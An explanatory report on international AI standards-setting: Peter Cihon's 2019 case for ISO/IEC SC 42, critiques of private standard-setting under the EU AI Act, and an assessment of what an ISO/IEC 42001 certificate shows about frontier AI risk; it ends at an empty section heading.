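# ISO/IEC SC 42 standards as AI safety governance: criticisms and assessments

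## The committee that writes AI standards, and Peter Cihon's 2019 case for using it

SC 42 is the committee that writes international standards for artificial intelligence. Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run it through JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology, so its full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its standards are published definitions, methods or requirements that nobody has to follow. Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI still see SC 42 as a ready-made way to spread safety practices across borders. Critics doubt that private committees should write such rules, or that a certificate is good evidence that a powerful model is safe.

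Countries join SC 42 as members through their national bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Each national body appoints its country's experts and casts its vote, and a mirror committee within it prepares the country's positions. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), by September 2025 the committee had 49 participating (voting) members, 26 observing members and more than 800 experts. It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way.

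A standard starts as a proposal, and the participating members vote on whether to take it up. A working group of experts then writes a draft, the national bodies comment, and a revised text goes out for one or two formal ballots. The committee aims for consensus, which in ISO's usage means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a point of substance, though some members may still disagree. The process is slow. SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard for AI in October 2019 and approved a project plan a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and the standard came out in December 2023.

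That standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an outside auditor can certify the organisation against it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This definition covers welcome surprises as well as harmful ones, and the objectives are primarily those of the organisation making the assessment.

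Peter Cihon's case for SC 42 rests on the pressures and incentives that can lead companies to follow a voluntary standard. Legislators can cite the standard in regulations, and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules push governments to base product regulations on international standards. Government buyers can require it in tenders, and large companies can demand it in contracts with their suppliers. Insurers may offer lower premiums to firms that comply.

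### Why Cihon wanted standards

Cihon wrote *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. The report begins with competition between states. Governments offer incentives to attract AI companies. If strict rules might drive developers elsewhere, each government has a reason to keep its own rules light, even if no company ever moves. National regulation alone would then provide too little safety everywhere.

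Cihon grants in a footnote that scholars seldom observe such races to the bottom, because policy and corporate investment change slowly. He expects the stakes in AI to overcome that inertia but offers no evidence that they will, which weakens the premise. The rest of his argument doesn't depend entirely on the race, because shared rules could be useful to developers who distrust each other even if no government is weakening its regulations.

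Part of Cihon's case is that standards can build trust between laboratories. Laboratories that fear one another have reason to keep their research secret, and full openness is dangerous if the research itself is hazardous. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard tells its rivals something about its precautions without sharing its results. Cihon also expected standards to make AI development more efficient, which he recognized could speed up the race he feared. He thought safety standards and greater trust would offset this effect. That may be right, but it assumes that the safety standards get written, whereas the efficiency gains come from standards that industry wants anyway.

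Cihon favoured ISO and IEC over a new treaty organisation because they already exist, their standards reach most of the world, and they have procedures for settling disputes among experts. He did not think the experts were neutral. Technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each benefiting different parties. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, for instance, it placed its experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. Cihon uses this example to encourage AI researchers, since it shows how much one motivated participant can do, but a critic could use it as a warning.

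### Network and enforced standards

Cihon classifies standards by what they govern and why anyone would follow them. A standard can govern a product or the process by which an organisation works. Firms adopt a network standard because they benefit from doing what others do, as with telephones that can call each other. An enforced standard requires a firm to accept a burden for other people's benefit, as with pollution, so each firm is tempted to leave compliance to the others.

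| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi protocols (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced** | CE marking for safety, health and environmental protection in Europe | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

Game theorists would call the network case a coordination game and the enforced case a prisoner's dilemma. Some simple algebra, which is not in Cihon's report, shows the difference. Suppose a precaution costs a firm *c* and produces a total benefit *b*, of which the firm receives only a share *s*. Left alone, the firm takes the precaution only if *sb* > *c*. If *b* > *c* but *sb* < *c*, the precaution is worthwhile overall but the firm loses by taking it, so somebody has to add a reward or a penalty, *r*, large enough that *sb* + *r* > *c*.

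Standards are hard to enforce in basic research because nothing is being sold or shipped. Customers can refuse to buy an uncertified product, a ministry can exclude an uncertified bidder, and customs officers can stop a shipment, but an experiment on a new training method has no buyer and crosses no border. Cihon concluded that the further a practice is from ordinary market transactions, the harder it is to get firms to adopt a standard for it. He also concluded that an enforced process standard for safety in basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers themselves, and he knew of no precedent for one.

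Cihon's point still holds, but more narrowly, because AI research is closer to the market than when he wrote. The companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also sell access to those models, so a large customer could in principle ask how the seller trained and tested them. But the customer would mostly be asking about its own exposure to leaks, errors and legal liability. It has much less reason to pay for precautions that protect third parties, and it has no say over a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

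### SC 42 or IEEE

SC 42 had a competitor in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional organisation behind the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards. The IEEE had started a series of standards on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016, and in early 2019 its work was further along than SC 42's. One IEEE draft dealt with how to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely. SC 42's working group on trustworthiness was writing no standards, only three technical reports on bias, the robustness of neural networks and trustworthiness in general.

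Cihon still judged SC 42 the better place for long-term effort because he saw better prospects for spreading and enforcing its standards. Governments require ISO standards in their regulations, but he searched for similar requirements for IEEE standards and found none. IEEE had declared only in 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles for international standards, and nobody had tested whether trade rules would treat its standards as international. ISO, unlike IEEE, had a record of spreading enforced standards. Governments also have more influence in ISO and IEC than in IEEE, and earlier research suggested that state involvement makes enforced standards work better. Public buyers commonly cite both ISO/IEC and IEEE standards, so procurement gave neither an advantage.

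These are all reasons to expect that an SC 42 standard will be widely adopted, whether or not it is any good. Cihon described ISO's AI work as aimed mainly at market efficiency and IEEE's at ethics, and warned that both might fail to address safety in fundamental research. His preference for SC 42 therefore makes sense only together with his call for safety researchers to join it.

### The ISO 14001 precedent

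Cihon cited ISO 14001, a standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment, as evidence that firms will pay for an enforced process standard. In 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility and no general law required it. The standard had also reached middling firms that did not market themselves as green. This matters for AI because the laboratories that most need a standard are probably not the careful ones.

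The precedent does establish that a voluntary process standard can spread widely at real cost. But the numbers count certificates, not reductions in pollution, and Cihon says outright that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. He drew the modest conclusion that standards for AI would be an incomplete solution too. (Whether certified firms polluted less than others is a separate empirical question.)

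Cihon also passes over a difference in regulation. By his own account, firms sought the certificate partly to improve their standing with environmental regulators, who already had inspectors and the power to punish. Part of the reward *r* therefore came from the state, even though the standard was voluntary. In 2019 no comparable regulator oversaw AI research, so a certificate would not have brought a laboratory this benefit.

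Functional safety standards are arguably a closer precedent than ISO 14001. Engineers, including those at carmakers and nuclear plant builders, use them to assess the risks of a system in operation and reduce those risks to a tolerable level. These standards deal with accidents directly, and regulators often back them. Cihon noted that they cover equipment intended for service and do not apply directly to the process of cutting-edge research.

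### Two prototype standards

Cihon sketched two useful standards that SC 42 could write. The first, for safety procedures in research, could begin as a checklist. Before starting an experiment, researchers would write down a precise specification of what the system should do, the measures they had taken to make it robust, and their methods for checking and controlling its behaviour. He took these headings from DeepMind's safety team.

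Later versions would add enforceable requirements. One standard would define high-risk projects or sort projects into risk classes, another would list the practices a laboratory must follow in each class, and others would cover monitoring and certification. In the most developed version, an outside certifier could verify compliance by watching in real time how researchers used large amounts of computing hardware. Cihon conceded that this kind of enforcement might be novel. It would also run into the incentive problem again, because no developer has an obvious reason to grant the access it needs.

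He also hoped for an effect on culture. Researchers might have to answer software prompts about risks and safeguards before starting a training run, and repetition would make the questions routine. This is the most speculative part of the report because it relies on sociological theory about institutions rather than any measured case. People who answer the same questions every day may also learn to answer them without thinking.

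Cihon's second prototype standard would set a common way to measure what AI systems can do. It would help decide which systems the safety standard should treat as dangerous, and it could give governments agreed quantities to write into a treaty. Cihon compared it with ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris Agreement on climate change. Benchmarks for single tasks already existed, and one called GLUE combined nine tests of language understanding. But no framework turned such scores into a general account of capability, and Cihon warned that a measurement standard could not go beyond what the science supported.

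The two prototypes depend on each other, because a rule that applies above a threshold of danger requires a way to measure danger, and the measurement has no effect unless a rule uses it. AI companies have since combined the two in their frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which model abilities trigger which tests and safeguards. So the design was sensible, but companies adopted it through their own policies, without an international committee or a vote by national bodies.

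### Where the trade rules stop

The WTO route is the most ambitious of Cihon's mechanisms because it would bind governments. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a WTO member that regulates a product must use the relevant international standard if one exists and is effective and appropriate. The rule covers existing regulations as well as new ones, so a new ISO standard can open an existing national law to challenge. Members must also notify the WTO of their rules, and other members can bring a dispute.

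Cihon himself lists serious limits to the agreement. It covers products and the processes that bear on them, but not standards for fundamental research, where he most wanted help. It does not require countries to regulate at all. Scholars disagree on whether it covers digital goods with no physical form, and if trade law treats software as a service, much of AI falls outside it. A government may also depart from an international standard when urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security arise, provided it gives notice and justifies the departure. Governments that regard advanced AI as a security matter could easily invoke this exception.

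There has been little enforcement even for ordinary goods. Cihon cites WTO figures from 2015 of some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and six disputes, and adds that few disputes under the agreement had ended successfully. The small number of disputes could mean that governments settle their differences quietly. In December 2019, eight months after his report, the WTO's appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments. This weakened a route that Cihon had already described as limited.

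The agreement also poses a risk for anyone who wants strict rules. If SC 42 adopts a weak product standard, a country with a tougher law may have to defend that law against claims that it is a barrier to trade. The safety exception should protect many such laws, but countries would still face pressure to follow the international standard, whatever its quality.

That leaves national regulation, procurement and private contracts. Contracts can require firms to follow process standards, which the trade agreement mostly cannot do. The US Department of Defense, for example, has used an international standard on the life cycle of engineered systems in its tenders and then checked whether contractors complied. But individual project managers choose whether to cite the standard and which parts to drop, so even a powerful buyer enforces only the requirements it keeps, and only on firms that seek its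 contracts.

### What has happened since 2019

Cihon expected governments to take AI standards seriously, and they have. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members of SC 42, with six published standards and 22 in development. In September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing members, with 40 published documents and 61 active projects.

He also expected countries to compete over standards, because if one country shapes a standard to suit its own firms, others have to join in or adapt to the result. His example was 5G telephony, where Chinese and American companies had fought over patents and technical choices. China has since actively pursued a role in international AI standards. Its 2024 guidelines set a target of taking part in at least 20 by 2026, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. In November 2026 a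 Chinese official said China had led 78, of which 29 were foundational and 49 were for particular sectors, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) describes a move from active participation to leadership.

The figure of 78 calls for caution because it is the government's own count, it includes projects still in development, and much of the sector work, such as that on logistics or water supply, belongs to other committees. According to ISO, Americans hold the chair of SC 42, until the end of 2027, and its secretariat. Evidence that rivalry has harmed the committee is harder to find. Members passed resolutions at the October 2024 meeting unanimously unless the record noted otherwise, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). But such resolutions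 are largely procedural, and the hard bargaining over a text happens earlier, in working groups and written comments.

Cihon's most pessimistic forecast has held up best. ISO's June 2026 list of SC 42 projects has no title on frontier AI or on safety in basic research. The projects closest to his prototypes are a draft framework for describing the methods and capabilities of AI systems, a project on red teaming (testing by people who try to make a system fail) that had barely started, and draft guidance on the risks of generative AI. Titles are poor evidence of what the documents will contain, and the capabilities framework may prove useful, but describing what a system can do falls short of measuring whether it is dangerous. One working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" in SC 42's business plan among its ideas for five or more years ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence,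 usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

Part of the problem is that SC 42 works slowly. Its basic vocabulary dates from 2022, and an amendment to add generative AI was still a draft in June 2026.

SC 42 has moved faster on certification. After ISO/IEC 42001, it published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations. Together they provide a process standard with outside checks, which looks like the enforced kind that Cihon wanted. It could equally work like a network standard, if firms mainly buy the certificate to reassure customers and win contracts. In that case it would spread easily, because it would require little that firms would not have done anyway.

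The law has also changed, though partly in ways that bypass SC 42. The European Union asked its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support its AI Act. SC 42 cooperates with their joint committee, and some of its texts may come into use in Europe. But Cihon hoped governments would give SC 42's standards legal force, and in the EU that force attaches to European standards.

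## Private standard-setting under the EU AI Act: who writes the rules and who can read them

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and puts most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The Act states these duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to European standards. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, but mostly for physical safety. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show that a product respects fundamental rights.

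### From Article 17 to EN 18286

Quality management serves as the example here because it was the first of the Act's requirements to be covered by a cited standard. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. It does not specify how thorough these must be, except that they should be in proportion to the provider's size. A provider relying on the Act alone would have to guess whether its procedures were good enough.

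The Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. The two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, wrote a draft on quality management and opened it to public comment in autumn 2025, with national bodies collecting the comments. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status, among them the European trade union and equality body networks, could also comment, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

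That citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that a provider following EN 18286 meets the parts of Article 17 the standard covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary. The standard's wording is especially important because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, with no outside auditor required to review their procedures before the system goes on sale.

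### Are the standards really voluntary?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposed Act's reliance on private standard-setting. Their criticism concerned CEN and CENELEC, not SC 42. They noted that the Commission had taken much of the draft's wording from a 2008 decision on product safety, and they doubted that the same approach could protect rights.

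Their argument starts from the provider's incentives. A provider may ignore the standards and interpret the law itself, but it must then defend its interpretation at its own expense. Following the standards is cheaper and safer, so most providers will do that. The people who write the standards therefore make the real rules, even though the standards are voluntary in name. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, and the Commission itself says that companies want harmonised standards for the legal certainty they bring.

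The rules involve value judgements. Article 9, for instance, requires providers to reduce a system's risks until what remains is "acceptable", and the Act does not specify how much bias in a hiring tool would be acceptable. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards doesn't resolve this, because it calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices but also for standards that avoid interpreting the law. A standard that fixed a maximum difference in error rates between ethnic groups would be interpreting the law, while one that required each provider to choose and document its own limit would leave room for arbitrary choices.

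Standards bodies usually prefer to specify processes rather than outcomes. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory that this focus on process makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said a company could complete every required step against bias and still do harm. If they are right, private committees may decide less than Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared, but only because more of the decisions are left to individual companies.

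Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also objected that the European Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission pointed out that Parliament and the member states can lodge a formal objection. But they can object only after the Commission has cited the standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

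The boldest criticism is that delegating standard-setting to private bodies may be unlawful. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European authority may give a private body clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion over policy. Deciding which risks to people's rights are acceptable appears to involve that kind of discretion.

Defenders of the system usually argue that nobody has delegated any power, because the standards are voluntary and the Commission reviews them before they have legal effect. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice weakened the claim that the standards are voluntary by ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law. But it did not treat the system as unlawful, and it strengthened the argument from Commission review by relying on the Commission's duty to monitor the work and check the final drafts. Whether the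 Meroni argument succeeds for AI probably depends on how substantive the Commission's review is.

The Commission has given two different accounts of that review. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" of the standards and could only decide whether to endorse them (European Commission, 2025). A year later it told the Ombudsman that it fully accepted its duty of detailed monitoring. By then seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

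The Commission's role is more than a formality, but the Commission still maintains that it may only check whether a standard matches the law, not interfere in its technical content. That distinction is clear enough for a standard on the strength of a bolt, but harder to draw for one on discrimination, where the choice of what to measure is both technical and legal.

### Who sits on the committee

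The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, used interviews in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) to find out what keeps civil society groups out of standard-setting. The obstacles included the time and money required, an obscure process and a lack of awareness that standards matter for rights. Interviews can help explain why groups stay away, but not how unbalanced a committee is as a result.

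Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) tried to measure who takes part in JTC 21. The committee publishes no list of members, so the Observatory searched social media and other online sources for people who said they took part, and found 143. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 (16 percent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 percent) came from civil society. The remaining 29 belonged to none of these groups. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

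The sample is not random because it contains only people who advertised their role, and consultants looking for clients have more reason to do that than civil servants. By contrast, the committee's own survey from March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to the Commission. But the results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't see how many experts answered or who counted as independent, which might include self-employed consultants. Two months before the survey began, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

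Industry appears to have by far the largest bloc and perhaps a majority. A head count may also understate its influence. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled that seven people from seven countries who made the same point all had the same line manager. Companies also tend to arrive with internal policies that can serve as a first draft. These accounts come from a few insiders, most of them critical of the process, but the rules allow what they describe.

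The Commission replies that standards need people who know how AI systems are built, and that the companies that will use a standard have a fair claim to help write it. It adds that EU law gives societal organisations a recognised role. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group of JTC 21. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards, the body for smaller firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The EU pays an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

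Affected groups can take part in standard-setting, with public funding. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the start. But these groups' resources are limited, and the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that long procedures, costs and a shortage of skills still held them back.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its case to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, with public minutes, a balanced membership and disclosure of each expert's employer and clients. The Commission answered that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would shut out every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but experts could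 still disclose them and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to bring in more of civil society. She also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more openness and suggested ways to do so (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. She has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

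### Who can read the standards

Article 17 is free to read, but EN 18286, which gives the article most of its practical content, is sold, for example as a download (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). A start-up that wants to follow the standard has to buy it, as does a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the maker of a hiring tool should have done. The standards bodies respond that sales help fund the work. If the texts were free, the money would have to come from governments or from higher membership fees, which could drive out poorer participants.

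The Court of Justice changed the law on access to harmonised standards in March 2024 with its judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled for the groups, reasoning that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects and that the public's interest in reading the law outweighs those commercial interests.

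The judgment obliges the Commission to disclose a standard to people who ask for it, but it did not abolish copyright in standards or order CEN and CENELEC to publish them for free. The Commission reads it as covering only standards that the Commission has already cited. On that reading, EN 18286 has been open to requests since October 2026, but the committee's working drafts, agendas and minutes remain closed. Anjinho noted in a letter of April 2026, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

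Outsiders can read a draft standard during the public comment period. The Greek standards body, for instance, posted the October 2025 text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its comment site. However, outsiders cannot see who asked for a requirement to be weakened, or why. Confidentiality may help experts speak frankly, but it also makes the charge of corporate capture nearly impossible to prove or refute.

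ISO and IEC have a direct stake in this dispute because many European standards reproduce their texts. In late 2024 they sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over its release of such standards. The case matters for SC 42 because any of its texts that became a harmonised standard for AI could become available free on request.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European bodies can adopt an ISO or IEC text as their own, and JTC 21 has adopted several from SC 42, including the basic vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), a framework for describing machine learning systems (ISO/IEC 23053) and the guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894). An adopted text becomes a European standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission also cites it.

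JTC 21 has mostly had to write new standards for the Act's requirements. Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, explained why in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while the existing international standards mostly covered risks to the organisation and its objectives. The researchers also wanted requirements that apply to the AI system itself and are specific enough to check.

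Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants with disabilities. A company that follows ISO's definition of risk could record this as a minor risk to its reputation and take no further action. The problem would count as serious if the company made fair treatment one of its objectives, but that is the company's choice. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whatever the company's objectives are.

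The Commission came to the same conclusion when it examined ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17. EN 18286 covers that article instead, and JTC 21 has a separate project, prEN 18228, for risk management. The ruling is serious evidence against the idea that governments can protect the public by adopting SC 42's standards unchanged, though it concerns only one article of one law and doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 useless.

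The legal criticism of CEN and CENELEC mostly does not apply to SC 42, because SC 42's texts have no legal force of their own in the EU and so involve no delegation that the Meroni doctrine could forbid. The criticism about participation applies more strongly. No public authority has to review SC 42's texts before publication, no parliament can object to them, and the Commission's evaluation found that the EU-funded societal organisations have difficulty contributing to international standards. Hallensleben observed that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. One expert on JTC 21 said that a reason to work in Europe at all was to have only Europeans in the room, but then described meetings with no other European present.

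### Delay, and the case for a public track

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. When it became clear that most would be very late, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let drafts skip the final vote if they did well in the public comment round, and to have small groups of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. These changes saved months, but they removed one chance for national bodies to stop a bad text, and small drafting groups favour people who can work on standards full time.

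In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

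In December 2026, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems have a year left to comply. They have EN 18286 for quality management, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one part of a broader suite, and a good quality management system does not replace the standards on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy. Late standards hurt small providers most because small firms can least afford lawyers to interpret the Act.

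In 2025 experts at Birmingham proposed a separate public track for standards where rights are at stake, with public authorities responsible for them. This would largely answer the objections about delegation and paywalls. The main objection to the proposal is that regulators lack the technical staff to write standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre have the expertise to review every standard for the Act without outside consultants, but reviewing a draft takes much less work than writing one. A public drafting team would also still depend on companies for knowledge of how their systems work.

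It seems more realistic for public authorities to decide how much risk or bias is acceptable and for committees of engineers to work out how to measure it. The Commission could try this without a new law, because Article 41 of the Act already lets it write "common specifications" if harmonised standards are late or do too little for fundamental rights. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

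## What an ISO certificate shows about frontier AI risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that an outside auditor had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). The company called the certificate independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating AI risks, which fairly describes what the standard covers. The certificate is much weaker evidence that the models themselves are safe, though a customer could easily read it that way.

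### What the standard requires and what an auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same outline as ISO's older management standards for quality and information security. An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top management adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and provides resources. The organisation then assesses its AI risks and, separately, the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society, including from foreseeable misuse. It chooses measures to reduce the risks, checks them through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and corrects the failures it finds.

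An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a vendor's guide. The controls cover matters such as data quality, testing, documentation and how staff can report concerns. An organisation does not have to adopt them all, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that lists the ones it uses and explains why it left out the rest.

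The impact assessment partly addresses the Joint Research Centre's complaint that ISO approaches risk from the organisation's point of view. A company must consider harm to outsiders and take the results into account in its risk assessment. But the standard doesn't limit how much of that harm the company may accept. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its own managers approve whatever risk remains.

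Private firms, not ISO, do the audits and issue the certificates. Auditors normally read the organisation's documents first, then interview staff and sample records to see whether practice matches the documents. If the policy requires a senior manager to approve each release, the auditor looks for the approvals. The certificate lasts three years, with a check every year.

Certifiers have their own rules. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, says it works under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, reproduces many clauses from both standards. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. Its audit team must be able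 to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

These are sensible protections, but they leave the choice of expertise largely to the certifier. The checklist's examples of technical fields include natural language processing, fraud detection and healthcare. A certifier could decide that auditing a frontier developer requires a specialist in biological weapons, or that knowledge of language models is enough. The rules also require certifiers to carry insurance, which according to a note "is not product liability". It covers damage from an organisation's breaches of ISO/IEC 42001, so the insurance, like the certificate, concerns the organisation rather than its products.

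### What Anthropic's certificate covers

A certificate is valid only for its stated scope. For example, A-LIGN (2025) certified that the software company Automation Anywhere has a management system for the AI products it delivers to customers, including features that run on other companies' models.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a scope. An Anthropic help page lists the standard among the credentials for the company's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and directs readers to a company portal to request the documents. That suggests a scope centred on what the company sells. A certificate limited to commercial products would not cover the period before a developer's most capable model goes on sale, when the developer is usually already using it internally.

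Public information about other developers is no clearer. In an August 2026 article for CEPA, a policy research centre, Anda Bologa named OpenAI among the companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated a few weeks earlier, lists security and privacy standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. Bologa pointed out that the certificate does not guarantee that Claude cannot be misused. She still thought it valuable to nervous corporate customers, which fits the suspicion that the standard spreads because it helps firms win contracts.

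### A biological weapons risk, step by step

Suppose a certified developer builds a model that may be able to help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The developer then has to make a series of decisions under the standard.

| Step | What the developer must do | What the developer decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Define the activities the system covers | Whether research and internal use are included |
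| Impact assessment | Consider foreseeable misuse and its effects on society | Which dangerous abilities to test, and how thoroughly |
| Risk criteria | Write down how it separates acceptable from unacceptable risk | Where to draw the line |
| Treatment | Choose safeguards and justify the controls it omits | How reliable a safeguard must be |
| Remaining risk | Have managers approve it | When to delay a release or stop training |
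| Audit and correction | Look for failures and fix them | Whether the criteria themselves were too lax |

Suppose two developers run the same trial. Volunteers without biological training complete 10 percent of a harmless practice task on their own and 30 percent with the model's help. The first developer holds back any model that at least doubles how much volunteers complete, so it doesn't release this one. The second holds back a model only if volunteers can complete the whole task with its help, so it does. Both can keep their certificates if they followed their own criteria and documented their decisions.

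An auditor could object if the second developer broke its own rule, for example by releasing a model that had enabled volunteers to finish the task. This check is useful because commercial pressure may tempt a company to ignore an inconvenient policy. But it works best when the policy is strict, because a company with a lax policy can do more without violating it.

Developers would ask better questions if they followed ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to decide how they will measure consequences and likelihood, and how they will treat combinations of risks. A developer would then have to consider how a 20-point improvement on a practice task affects the chance of an attack. The standard sets no threshold for when that chance is too high, and auditors cannot certify organisations against it because it contains only guidance.

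Developers also revise their criteria. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on the company's updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and on its threshold for automated AI research. Changing a threshold can be the right response to new evidence, and the standard calls for continual improvement. However, a company can loosen a threshold through the same approved procedure it would use to tighten one.

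The same report disclosed a lapse of the kind a management system is meant to catch. According to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous content), which affected its rating of chemical and biological risk. A critic would stress the gap's length, while a defender could answer that the company found the gap, disclosed it and revised the rating. Because the certificate's scope isn't published, outsiders can't tell whether the certified system covered those filters.

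### METR's reviews of a claim about harm

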